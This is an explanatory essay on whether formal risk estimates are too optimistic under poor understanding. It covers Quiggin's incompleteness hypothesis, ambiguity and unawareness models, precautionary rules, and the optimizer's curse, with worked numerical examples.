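# Whether formal risk estimates are too optimistic when a problem is poorly understood

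## What it means for a risk estimate to be optimistic

A formal risk estimate is a probability, an expected loss or an expected net benefit computed from an explicit model of what can happen. Engineers compute such estimates for reactors and spacecraft, economists compute them for dams and railways, and regulators rely on them to decide what to allow. In *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) proposed that these estimates are generally too optimistic, and more so the less people understand the problem. He called this the incompleteness hypothesis because he attributed the error to the factors that any model leaves out. Other writers have reached similar conclusions using statistical arguments, while critics have replied that the estimates err in both directions or are too pessimistic. The dispute belongs to decision theory,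 the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

### Building an estimate

An analyst starts by listing the states of the world that matter to the decision and that nobody involved controls. She gives each state a probability, works out what each available act would lead to in each state, puts a value on those outcomes, and adds the values up, weighting each by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Walking dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. In general, the expected utility of an act A is

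EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P is the probability of each outcome if the person chooses A, and U is its utility, a number for how strongly she prefers it.

The spacing of those numbers matters as well as their order. Suppose the same three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8. The ranking has not changed, but taking the umbrella now yields 4 and leaving it yields 4.4, so the advice reverses. Similarly, the number an analyst assigns to the worst outcome of a risky technology can determine the whole result.

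Utility also differs from money. Expected *value* is the same weighted sum with outcomes in dollars. The eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, on sale for 9,000. Its expected value is 10,000, so a rich man may sensibly buy it. A pauper who would be ruined by losing should not, because the ducats he could lose matter more to him than the ones he could gain. Quiggin notes that expected value is the special case of expected utility in which utility rises in proportion to wealth. Economists normally assume instead that utility rises more slowly as wealth grows, so people prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value.

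Suppose a town must decide whether to license a chemical warehouse. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a leak costing $2 million and a 0.1 per cent chance of an explosion costing $1 billion; otherwise nothing happens. The expected annual loss is $0.1 million from leaks plus $1 million from explosions, or $1.1 million. If the warehouse brings in $3 million a year, its expected net benefit is $1.9 million a year.

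The three possible losses and their probabilities form a *distribution*. A *point estimate* is a single number that stands in for it, such as the most likely loss, which is zero, or the average loss, which is $1.1 million. The council could not learn from either number that it would lose a billion dollars one year in a thousand, and a warehouse that lost exactly $1.1 million every year would have the same average. Quiggin observes that planners still very commonly work from one projection of the future, often using the most likely value for each unknown. For the warehouse, that method would give an estimated loss of zero.

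### Three things an estimate can be optimistic about

An optimistic estimate understates the probability or size of a harm, or overstates the net benefit of an action. An estimate can make one of these errors without making the others. The table compares the town's estimate with four scenarios that might be true.

| | Chance of explosion per year | Cost of explosion | Expected loss | Yearly income | Net benefit |
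|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town's estimate | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000m | $1.1m | $3m | +$1.9m |
| Costlier explosion | 1 in 1,000 | $4,000m | $4.1m | $3m | −$1.1m |
| Likelier but smaller explosion | 2 in 1,000 | $500m | $1.1m | $3m | +$1.9m |
| Disappointing income | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000m | $1.1m | $1m | −$0.1m |
| Likelier explosion | 2 in 1,000 | $1,000m | $2.1m | $3m | +$0.9m |

If an explosion would cost four times as much as the town assumed, its estimate of the probability was right but its expected loss was far too low. If explosions are twice as likely but half as costly, the town understated the probability of a catastrophe but still got the expected loss right. If income is lower than expected, it judged the danger correctly but overrated the project. The last row is perhaps the most difficult for anyone trying to prove that optimism does damage, because the town was optimistic about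 the probability, the expected loss and the net benefit, and granting the licence was still the right decision.

Whether an estimate is optimistic also depends on the action being judged. Suppose the council overestimates the danger and refuses the licence. Its estimate was pessimistic about the warehouse but optimistic about the refusal, the option it chose. Someone who finds that officials exaggerate hazards and someone who finds that decision-makers overrate their own choices may therefore be describing the same error.

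The table also depends on knowing the true figures. Nobody knows them for a one-off project, so the estimate has to be compared with one from a better model. Quiggin says his hypothesis relies on an "encompassing model", which is more complete than the one in use and would give more accurate estimates.

### Bias, scatter and calibration

Risk estimates lean optimistic when they are too low on average, which is a stronger claim than that they are often wrong. Suppose two teams of five analysts each estimate how many leaks a group of plants had last year, and the logbooks show that there were 100. The first team's estimates are 70, 90, 95, 115 and 130, and the second team's are 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82. The average miss is about the same, 18 leaks for the first team and 20 for the second. But the first team's estimates average 100, so they have scatter and no bias. The second team's average 80,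 with hardly any scatter and an optimistic bias of 20 leaks.

The two teams' errors also need different remedies. Averaging more of the first team's estimates brings the answer closer to 100, while averaging more of the second team's only increases confidence in 80. The second team's estimates need to be raised by 20, but nobody can work out that correction without a known answer to compare against. Either team could have produced a single estimate of 80, so we can learn little about bias from one famous blunder.

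Risk estimates are often wrong by a large factor, so whether a set of them is biased can depend on how one measures bias. If the true value is 100, estimates of 10 and 1,000 are each wrong by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, so they show no bias when errors are measured as ratios. But their arithmetic mean is 505, about five times the true value.

The relevant test for probabilities is *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 5 per cent of the events to which she gives a 5 per cent chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. If she gives each of 200 projects a 5 per cent chance of failure, around 10 should fail. If 30 do, her forecasts were optimistic as a group, even though nobody can identify a particular forecast as mistaken. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Someone who gives every day of the year the town's average frequency of rain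 will be well calibrated, but her forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Calibration is hard to check for catastrophes because the test needs many cases. Checking a claimed chance of 1 in 100,000 a year takes several hundred thousand years of operation, which only a large fleet of similar machines could supply.

For the same reason, one accident cannot refute a low probability. An analyst who puts the chance of an explosion at 1 in 1,000 a year expects one about every two years among 500 such warehouses. An accident is still evidence. If another analyst puts the chance at 1 in 100, an explosion in a given year is ten times more likely on the higher estimate, so an observer who sees one should multiply the odds in favour of that estimate by ten. An observer who began at 99 to 1 in favour of the lower estimate would still favour it by about 10 to 1. A hundred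 years without an explosion at one warehouse is weaker evidence. It has a probability of about 90 per cent on the lower estimate and 37 per cent on the higher one, a ratio of only about two and a half.

That arithmetic compares two numbers within one account of how explosions happen. An accident that occurs in a way nobody had listed undermines the estimate more, because it shows that the list was incomplete.

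### Ambiguity, unawareness and deep uncertainty

The early theory of choice dealt with the easiest case, in which probabilities are objectively known. Heal and Millner (2017) trace it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 analysed lotteries such as coin tosses and die rolls. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases where no objective probabilities exist. He showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if using their own probabilities, which are now usually interpreted as degrees of belief.

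*Ambiguity* exists when several probability distributions fit the evidence and there is no basis for choosing one. The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes in its companion entry on rivals to expected utility. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each choice looks sensible, but no single set of probabilities supports both, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that black is more likely.

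One response replaces the single distribution with a set in which the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A very cautious chooser scores each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. If winning the $100 has a utility of 1, red scores 1/3 and black 0, while "black or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3. She therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as people commonly do. A milder rule averages the lowest expected utility with the expected utility under her best estimate, giving the best estimate more weight the more she trusts it.

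The entry also describes three tennis matches, an example from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. A bettor knows that the players in the first match are evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is far better, but not which one. She should presumably give each player a 50 per cent chance in all three matches, but it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first, the match she understands. A point estimate of 50 per cent doesn't show this difference in what she knows. If the evidence about the warehouse fits any risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, an estimate of "1 in 1,000" leaves out that uncertainty too.

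*Unawareness* is a more basic lack of knowledge. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, describe the world as a list of yes-or-no propositions. Some depend on nature, such as whether a force-five hurricane hits Galveston, and others depend on the decision-maker, such as whether she insures her Houston house against flood. Twenty propositions give over a million possible states. A real decision-maker considers only some of the propositions, and reasons inside what Savage called a small world.

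Being unaware of an event differs from thinking it impossible. Someone who gives a flood zero probability is certain that there will be no flood and will bet accordingly, while someone who has never thought of floods has no view either way. Schipper's behavioural test in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* is that a person is unaware of an event if and only if her choices give no weight to either the event or its opposite.

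Leaving things out does not always lead to a bad choice. Grant and Quiggin prove that the best choice in the small world remains part of the best choice in the full one if the considered and unconsidered parts of the problem affect utility separately, either by simple addition or in a restricted multiplicative form. In the multiplicative case, the events in one part must also be statistically independent of the events in the other. The condition on utility holds, for example, for a person whose gains and losses are sums of money and whose dislike of risk does not change with her wealth. The warehouse could easily fail both conditions. The council may not have thought about a flood that sets off an explosion and also blocks the road for the fire engines, which would directly affect the danger it is trying to judge. Even when the conditions hold, they support only the choice between options,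 not the estimate of how well things will go.

Policy analysts use the broader term *deep uncertainty* for problems with several of these gaps at once. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define it as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right conceptual models, the probability distributions for the key variables, or how to value the alternative outcomes. The DMDU Society, an association of professionals who work on such decisions, adds which consequences to consider. Both definitions count disagreement as well as ignorance, so a problem may be deeply uncertain for a committee whose members disagree, even if each is sure of her own answer.

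### The positions

Quiggin and writers with similar arguments hold that formal estimates tend to be optimistic, especially where understanding is poor. Their critics hold that the errors have no general direction or tend to be pessimistic. Some think analysts should correct any bias within expected-utility reasoning and then act on the result. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, is close to this view. He rejects strong precautionary rules and asks regulators to weigh society's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before they allow a risky activity. Others think poorly understood risks require a further rule alongside the estimate, usually some form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that restrict an activity with serious possible harms before anyone has proved those harms.

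## The view that incomplete models make risky choices look too good

Quiggin's incompleteness hypothesis holds that formal models leave things out and that the resulting errors are generally optimistic. Hardly anyone would deny the first claim, but the second is harder to establish, because an analyst can overlook a benefit as well as a harm. To support it, Quiggin arranges the standard methods of evaluating a risky project from the crudest to the most general, and argues that each is too favourable to risky options compared with the next.

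### The ladder of models

The crudest method is to plan from a single projection, which Quiggin calls the best-projection approach. Expected-value analysis uses the whole distribution instead. Suppose a tunnel has a 60 per cent chance of costing $100 million, a 10 per cent chance of costing $90 million and a 30 per cent chance of costing $180 million. The best projection is $100 million, but the expected cost is $123 million. The distribution is skewed because builders can save only a limited amount on a tunnel but can overspend by a lot.

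Best projections also tend to miss interactions. Suppose a late start and a wet season are independent, and each has a one-in-five chance of happening. Either alone would cost $1 million, but both together would flood the works and cost $50 million. An analyst who considers each risk only by itself expects to lose $0.4 million. The true expected loss is $2.32 million, $2 million of it from the 4 per cent chance that both happen.

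Quiggin claims only that skewness and interactions are unfavourable "more commonly than not", a generalisation from experience that has exceptions. Most experimental drugs fail and return nothing, so a planner who went by the most likely outcome would never fund one. That planner would be too pessimistic about drugs as a group if the occasional success pays for the failures. For large investment projects, though, a long record of planners overestimating returns supports Quiggin's claim.

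Relying on a single best projection also leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose a dam would gain $30 million if demand for water grows and lose $20 million if it doesn't, with even odds. Building now is worth $5 million on average. If the town will know next year whether demand has grown, waiting and building only if it has is worth $15 million on average, less the cost of the delay. A planner who works from a single projection assumes there is nothing left to learn, so she sees no reason to wait. Economists call the advantage of waiting *option value*. An irreversible action gives it up, so an analysis that omits it favours irreversible actions.

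Expected value is itself flawed, because it treats a dollar as equally important to a rich town and a ruined one, as Bernoulli's pauper illustrates. The chemical warehouse had an expected net benefit of $1.9 million a year. But if everything the town owns is worth $1.05 billion, and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, granting the licence is as bad as a sure loss of about $0.24 million. Planners sometimes try to allow for risk by discounting future returns at a higher rate. Quiggin objects that this penalises projects for being slow to pay off, whether or not they are risky. A higher rate can even make a risky path of economic growth look better, because a collapse in the distant future counts for less.

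Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability alone. In *rank-dependent utility*, which Quiggin helped create in the early 1980s, the weight also depends on how the outcome ranks from worst to best. A pessimist gives the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. If the council weights the explosion as though its chance were 3 in 1,000, the licence is worth −$0.1 million, even if it values every dollar equally.

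Here the bias does not always go in the direction Quiggin describes. The weighting he originally proposed was S-shaped, giving more weight to the best outcomes as well as the worst, and someone who weighs outcomes this way will overrate lottery tickets. He calls its effect on risky options ambiguous, but says it generally tends to make evaluations less favourable. He expects it to matter most for options with a small chance of a severe loss.

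All these methods assume that each option has one definite probability distribution. A council that follows the multiple-priors model instead judges each option by the least favourable distribution that fits the evidence, like the cautious bettor at Ellsberg's urn. If the explosion risk could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a year, the council uses 1 in 100, and the licence is worth −$7.1 million. This step of the ladder can never value an option more highly than a single distribution from the same set would, because the lowest value in a set cannot exceed any other. But that doesn't show that the single distribution was wrong. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the licence is worth +$2.8 million on average, and the cautious evaluation is much too pessimistic.

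Al-Najjar (2015), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Precautionary Principle*, objects to any rule of this kind. He argues that precaution does not need criteria based on ambiguity and pessimism, and that a rational policy process must be Bayesian, meaning that it works with one set of probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. Otherwise, he warns, policies may depend on sunk costs or suppress information that costs nothing.

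Ellsberg's urn shows how someone could refuse free information. Suppose the cautious bettor, who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", can find out whether the ball is yellow before she settles her bet. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, her bet wins only on black, and the urn might contain no black balls, so she will want to switch to the bet that wins on red. She can foresee that switch, and by her current preferences it would make her plan worse, so she would rather not be told. If Al-Najjar is right, the multiple-priors model is a poor standard for judging whether simpler models are too optimistic.

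At the top of the ladder, Quiggin drops the assumption that the decision-maker can list every possible state of the world. He uses the model of unawareness he developed with Grant, in which she considers only some of the propositions needed to describe the world. He thinks that adding a catch-all event labelled "something else" does not help much, and suggests that she might instead compare her problem with similar past cases and use rules of thumb that worked in them. But he does not prove that the propositions she has missed are mostly unfavourable, so his argument here relies on analogy.

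For the warehouse, the methods give the following values. The rank-dependent and multiple-priors rows count all dollars equally, to keep the separate effects apart.

| Method | Yearly value of the licence | What the council takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Best projection | +$3.0m | The most likely year, which has no accident |
| Expected value | +$1.9m | The chances of a leak and an explosion |
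| Expected utility | −$0.24m | The greater pain of losses that leave the town poor |
| Rank-dependent utility | −$0.1m | Extra weight on the worst outcome |
| Multiple priors | −$7.1m | The highest explosion risk that fits the evidence |
| Finite propositions | No figure | The chance that its list of accidents is too short |

### Whether a dislike of risk counts as optimism

In the expected-value, expected-utility and rank-dependent rows, the council assigns an explosion the same 1 in 1,000 chance and the same $1 billion cost. Only its attitude to such a loss differs. An insurer with thousands of similar warehouses could pay out $1.1 million a year for each, as the expected-value analysis predicted, and the town might still be right to refuse the licence.

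So the ladder combines two kinds of optimism. A council corrects a mistake about the world when it moves from the best projection to expected value, or when it discovers an accident it had never considered. When it moves from expected value to expected utility, it corrects a mistake about what it wants. Multiple priors fall somewhere between, since the council changes the probability it uses but picks the new one for being unfavourable. Both corrections matter to Quiggin, who is worried about overly optimistic decisions. If net benefit means benefit in utility, the expected-value analysis did overstate it. But accident records can reveal only mistakes about the world, and people's dislike of catastrophes is not evidence about whether they happen more often than analysts predict.

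Quiggin recognises that economists have long argued about this. In 1953 Maurice Allais held that people care about the spread of utility as well as its average, and defenders of expected utility replied that the curvature of the utility function already fully accounted for this. Quiggin concedes that rank-dependent utility makes little practical difference for moderate, symmetrical risks, because an economist who wrongly assumes expected utility will mistake a person's pessimism for extra curvature and predict roughly the same choices.

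### From the ladder to a general claim

Quiggin finds the same bias at each step and proposes what he calls the incompleteness meta-hypothesis. He argues that every formal model of choice under uncertainty, including those not yet built, gives incomplete estimates of how projects will turn out. "Incomplete estimates will generally be over-optimistic", he writes, and the error is larger when people understand the problem less well. He repeated the argument in a later version, *The Precautionary Principle in Environmental Policy and the Theory of Choice* (2005).

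The claim applies only to poorly understood problems, so it is not an objection to all risk calculations. A casino can rely on expected values because its games have known odds and people play them so often that the average return is nearly certain. According to Quiggin, expected utility also works well where there are no unlikely events with extreme outcomes. By contrast, the analysts who studied reactor accidents in the 1970s had considered the general type of accident that occurred at Three Mile Island but not the chain of faults and operator errors that made it worse.

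The ladder supports the meta-hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. Economists developed several of its models to represent aversion to risk or ambiguity, so naturally those models value risky options less. Without those models, the ladder has only the step from best projection to expected value and the unproved step to unconsidered possibilities. The first step is good evidence against planning from a single projection. It is weaker evidence about a careful analyst who already works with distributions, allows for interactions and includes the option to wait, and who is wrong only about things she has never thought of.

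The meta-hypothesis concerns how well people understand an option, whether or not the option is new. To conclude that formal analysis favours innovation, Quiggin adds the auxiliary hypothesis that people understand the consequences of innovations less well than those of the status quo. He thinks this holds when the status quo has lasted a long time. He also thinks it fits genetic engineering fairly well, since the status quo there includes centuries of crop and animal breeding as well as newer techniques such as embryo transfer.

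In other cases, there may be no settled status quo. Restricting nuclear power might lead to more coal-fired electricity, and Quiggin notes that both have possible harms that are poorly understood. Continuing current practice may also push a system into unfamiliar conditions, as he believes is happening with the climate. In such cases, calling one option the innovation doesn't show which estimate deserves more suspicion.

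### A decision-maker who sees half the game

Quiggin and Simon Grant built a model in which the bias has an exact size. *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin 2012), a working paper that became a journal article the following year, describes a decision-maker who must approve or reject a project that may cause damage. She knows about a modest kind of damage but has never thought of a severe kind.

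They model this as a game against nature. Nature moves first and determines what kind of world the decision-maker is in and whether damage will occur. The decision-maker then chooses whether to pay for a study and whether to approve the project. The *full game* contains every possible course of events. The *perceived game* is what remains after deleting the courses of events she has not considered and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to one.

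Suppose approval brings a benefit of 10. The world is equally likely to be a low-damage or a high-damage one, and the chance of damage is 0.1 in both. If damage occurs, the loss is 20 in a low-damage world and 400 in a high-damage world.

| Kind of world | Does damage occur? | Probability | Value of approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-damage | Yes | 0.05 | 10 − 400 = −390 |
| High-damage | No | 0.45 | 10 |
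| Low-damage | Yes | 0.05 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Low-damage | No | 0.45 | 10 |

The decision-maker sees only the last two rows. Rescaled to sum to 1, their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, so she values approval at 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 and approves the project. An observer who sees all four rows values approval at 10 − 0.05 × 400 − 0.05 × 20 = −11. Rejecting the project is worth zero, so approving it is a bad mistake.

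Her arithmetic was correct throughout. She was even right that the project has a one-in-ten chance of causing damage. She underestimated only how bad the damage could be. If q is the chance of a high-damage world, p the chance of damage, H the severe damage and L the modest damage, her estimate is too high by

q × p × (H − L) = 0.5 × 0.1 × 380 = 19,

which is the distance from 8 to −11. The formula also shows where the pessimism about unknowns comes in. Grant and Quiggin assume that H is larger than L. If the unconsidered damage were smaller than the known damage, her estimate would be too pessimistic. And if the thing she had missed were a windfall of 400 in place of the severe damage, the full value of approval would be 10 + 20 − 1 = 29. The model therefore gives the size of the bias once someone has supplied its direction.

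The model also shows that unawareness can make research look pointless. Suppose a study would reveal whether she is in a high-damage or a low-damage world. In the full game, she should reject the project in a high-damage world, where approval is worth 10 − 0.1 × 400 = −30, and approve it in a low-damage one, where approval is worth 8. The study would let her do this, for an average gain of 4. Without it, her best choice is to reject the project and get nothing, so the study is worth paying for if it costs less than 4. In the game as she perceives it, however, no result could change her decision, so she won't pay anything for the study.

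Nobody in her position can calculate the −11. Any rule that stops her from maximising her perceived expected value will seem wasteful to her, or at best harmless. Grant and Quiggin borrow the term *ecologically rational* to describe such a rule when it does better in the full game. They use this idea to defend two precautionary rules. One bans strategies open to unfavourable surprises, and the other is the same ban with an exception for cases where there is a fallback option.

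### Knowing that something is missing

A decision-maker has no reason to adopt such a rule unless she suspects that she has missed something. That suspicion is hard to express in formal logic. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, define a belief as something that is true in every course of events a person considers possible. They prove that, on this definition, nobody can believe that she is unaware of something, because the propositions available to her describe only courses of events that she has considered, and she is aware of all of those.

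They avoid this problem by using induction from experience. In their sense, a proposition has inductive support if the person believes it was once true and does not believe it was ever false. Anyone who has made a discovery knows that she was unaware of it beforehand, so "There are possibilities I have not considered" was true then. She can never have found that proposition to be false, so a single discovery is enough to support it.

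This is a low standard of evidence, because a proposition that no experience could ever count against will pass the test as soon as it has come true once. But the conclusion is so plausible that perhaps it doesn't need a stricter test. Grant and Quiggin say, however, that this sort of induction does not yield probabilities that a person could update as evidence arrived, so she can't put a 5 per cent chance on an unknown disaster and add it to her calculation. She also can't tell from having been surprised before whether the next surprise will be good or bad.

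Other people's mistakes are a second source of support for this view. Grant and Quiggin take an example from Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, in which the owner of a firm considers selling it. The buyer knows of a business opportunity that might raise the firm's value but is unaware of a possible lawsuit, while the owner knows about the lawsuit but is unaware of the opportunity. Each expects to gain from the sale at the other's expense. Yet each can see that the other has missed something important, and might reasonably wonder whether she has too. If either refuses to trade for that reason, the sale falls through, but nothing is lost, because it would only have moved money from one of them to the other.

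Past experience can also give people confidence that their model is complete. A player who has always noticed new possibilities several moves before they mattered may reason that, with only a few moves left, she has thought of everything relevant. Grant and Quiggin suggest that she treat her model as complete when the rest of the game is simple enough, and as incomplete above some level of complexity. This fits Quiggin's idea that errors grow as understanding shrinks, but it shows only that omissions become more likely in complicated problems.

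The impossibility result depends on how one represents unawareness. Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that it fails in an alternative approach, used by Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, which distinguishes explicit from implicit knowledge. In that approach, a person can know that she is unaware of something. The philosophical puzzle matters less to the bias than it might seem, because with either logic a decision-maker may realise that her list is incomplete and still have no idea what is missing.

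Grant and Quiggin (2015), in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, later gave this theory an axiomatic foundation, in which the agent's unawareness affects both the states of the world and the possible consequences. They showed that the resulting preferences can justify their two precautionary rules. *Financial market equilibrium with bounded awareness* (2020), by Quiggin and Guerdjikova, extended the theory to financial markets. Axioms can show that a cautious person is consistent, but the charge of optimism depends on the premise that the world will surprise her unpleasantly, which axioms cannot establish.

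### Whether most surprises are unpleasant

Grant and Quiggin say that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis restricted to known risks will underestimate the costs of poorly understood choices. Quiggin went further in 2004, saying that unpleasant surprises are more common than pleasant ones in problems like climate change.

Even as a conditional, this claim is imprecise, because the average surprise depends on the size of surprises as well as their number. If nine surprises out of ten are losses of 1 and the tenth is a gain of 20, most are unpleasant but the average is a gain of 1.1. Most surprises can also be pleasant while the average is a large loss, as when nine are gains of 1 and the tenth is a loss of 400. An estimate is too optimistic only if the omitted harms outweigh the omitted benefits when each is weighted by its probability.

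One reason to expect this is skewness, meaning that many projects can lose much more than they can gain. The warehouse can't earn more than its rent and fees, but it can destroy the neighbourhood. Another reason is that the parts of a system interact. *Complexity, Climate Change and the Precautionary Principle* (Quiggin, 2007) describes systems that change suddenly when some quantity crosses a threshold, and systems whose overall behaviour nobody could deduce from their parts. An analyst who studies the parts separately will miss such effects. But they aren't always harmful, and Quiggin points out that some nonlinear effects stabilise a system. For example, each additional tonne of carbon dioxide has a smaller direct warming effect than the one before.

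A more general reason is that people design things for the conditions they know about. A farmer chooses the crop that does best with the usual rainfall, and an engineer sizes a drain for the storms in the records. When conditions change unexpectedly, the design is no longer the best one available, and it may not work at all. If a machine needs a hundred parts to work together, there are many more ways for an accident to break it than to improve it. This argument is strong when applied to delicate, highly tuned systems. But it mainly shows that a design will do worse than one suited to the new conditions, not that it will do worse than forecast. A farmer whose crop needs little water may have a record harvest in an unusually sunny year, even though another crop would have done better still.

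Quiggin himself, however, gives examples of pleasant surprises. In 2004 he listed technological innovations that might make it cheap to reduce emissions, along with unknown feedbacks that could make climate change either milder or more severe. *Carbon pricing and the precautionary principle* (Quiggin 2013) considers the possibility that the climate proves much less sensitive to greenhouse gases than scientists believe, and the possibility of a cheap method of capturing carbon. He replies that cutting emissions would lose little in either case, since the unburned fuel would still be in the ground. That may well be a good reason for caution, but it concerns how much would be lost if the estimates were wrong and doesn't show which way they err.

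Research is the clearest counterexample, and it comes from the same theory. Grant and Quiggin compare a development project, whose outcomes are well understood, with research projects that may lead to discoveries nobody can foresee. For this comparison they assume that unforeseen discoveries never do harm, so the perceived value of research is never above its full value and is usually below it. Suppose a research project looks 3 units worse than the development project, but unforeseen discoveries would add 6 on average. Someone who trusts her model will reject the research project and miss an average gain of 3. Grant and Quiggin therefore recommend a research budget, which lets her choose research that looks worse than development as long as the apparent loss stays within a limit. They also remark that funders often ask for accurate predictions of what research will find, and that researchers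 commonly respond by applying for money to do work they have effectively finished.

The same reasoning about unawareness therefore leads to caution about hazards and boldness about research, depending on whether the analyst assumes bad surprises or good ones. The general meta-hypothesis seems hard to defend without a restriction, because research is about as poorly understood as any activity can be. By 2007 Quiggin had adopted one. He granted that surprises may be favourable in some systems, and applied his argument to a *domain of unfavourable surprises*, his term for a system with many unanticipated possibilities, most of them likely to be bad. He considers environmental health a typical example.

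The narrower claim is easier to defend, but applying it requires deciding which domain a problem belongs to before any surprises occur. The obvious guide is past surprises in similar problems, though these would have to include the pleasant ones, which seldom lead to an inquiry. New technologies are especially hard to classify. Quiggin gives genetic engineering as an example of an innovation that is less understood than the status quo. It could belong to either domain, since a modified crop might disrupt an ecosystem in ways no ecologist foresaw or have uses its developers never imagined.

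## How selection and scarce data bias estimates even in a complete model

Quiggin's argument depends on whether the possibilities that analysts miss are mostly bad. Estimates can also mislead people when analysts have listed every possible outcome and know the type of probability distribution, and lack only the data to estimate its parameters precisely. Even if each estimate is unbiased by itself, the people who use the estimates can still be too optimistic, because they act on the most attractive one, build a wall to match an estimate, or take comfort from a record too short to include a disaster.

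### Choosing the best of several estimates

Suppose a town is comparing three sites for a warehouse. Each would bring a net benefit of $2 million, but the council doesn't know that. Its consultants' estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $1 million. The council picks the site with the highest estimate, which will be $2.85 million on average. The chosen site will therefore bring an average of $0.85 million less than estimated, even though each consultant's estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

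The proof needs only unbiased estimates. Let b be the option that is truly best and w the option with the highest estimate. The estimate for w is never lower than the estimate for b, so

E(estimate of w) ≥ E(estimate of b) = true value of b ≥ E(true value of w).

On average, the winner's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher unless the errors are too small to affect which option wins.

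The disappointment grows with the number of options. For equally good options, it is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with ten and 2.04 with thirty. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the choice then depends less on error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) calculates the effect for three options with evenly spaced true values. The disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations if the values are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 if they are two apart and 0.07 if they are three apart. The original paper had understated these figures as 0.22, 0.05 and 0.00 because of a mistake in the simulation.

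If all the errors have the same spread and the council knows nothing else about the sites, the site with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though its estimate is inflated. The inflation does harm when the council compares that site with an alternative whose value it knows, such as building nothing. If ten sites would each lose the town $1 million, the highest of the ten estimates will average a gain of $0.54 million, and the council will often approve a warehouse it should have refused.

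The curse is worse for options that people understand poorly. Suppose the council must choose between an ordinary warehouse, which everyone knows is worth $2 million, and a novel chemical plant that is also worth $2 million but is hard to assess. If the error in the plant's estimate has a standard deviation of $1 million, the council will choose the plant only when the estimate is too high, and the overstatement will then average $0.8 million. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the average overstatement. When the council chooses the warehouse, it gets what it expected. Similarly, a regulator who picks out the most alarming of many hazards will tend to overestimate its danger.

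The curse disappears if there is only one option and the council would take it whatever the estimate. A council that approves a single project only if it looks promising is still selecting, so the curse still applies. It also disappears if the analyst has already shrunk each estimate towards the average for sites of that kind, using a prior that matches the true distribution of values among such sites. Her estimate for each site is then the average true value of all sites with the same evidence, and this holds for whichever site she picks.

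### Disappointment outside the sample

Optimisation software often selects among thousands of plans, and it usually scores them on the same data it used to find them. Suppose a town hires pumps every winter. Each winter it needs either none or ten, with equal probability, and each pump too many or too few costs $1,000. Any order from zero to ten has an expected cost of $5,000. A planner who doesn't know the odds looks at the last two winters and orders the number that would have cost least. Half the time, both winters needed the same number, so she orders that number and predicts a cost of zero. Otherwise she predicts $5,000. Her average prediction is $2,500, half the true expected cost.

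She went wrong by preparing only for the winters she has seen, and *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) explains the general bias in the same way. More data make her error smaller on average but more likely. Her average prediction rises to about $3,770 with ten winters of records and about $4,600 with a hundred. But the prediction is exactly right only if the town needed pumps in exactly half of the recorded winters, and otherwise it is too low. Her chance of being too optimistic therefore rises from 50 per cent with two winters to 75 per cent with ten and 92 per cent with a hundred. In many other problems the chance settles at some lower level, but *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that it does not vanish as the sample grows.

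Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, define *out-of-sample disappointment* as the probability that a decision's actual expected cost exceeds its predicted cost. They treat the optimizer's curse as the same phenomenon as overfitting in statistics and "error maximization" in finance, in which an investor who optimises a portfolio invests heavily in the assets whose estimated returns happen to be too high.

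*A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) proves that planners must overestimate costs if they want the chance of disappointment to fall exponentially as data accumulate. Van Parys and his colleagues found the smallest overestimate that achieves this. Their planner predicts the highest expected cost under any distribution sufficiently close to the data, which makes the overestimate roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the observed costs.

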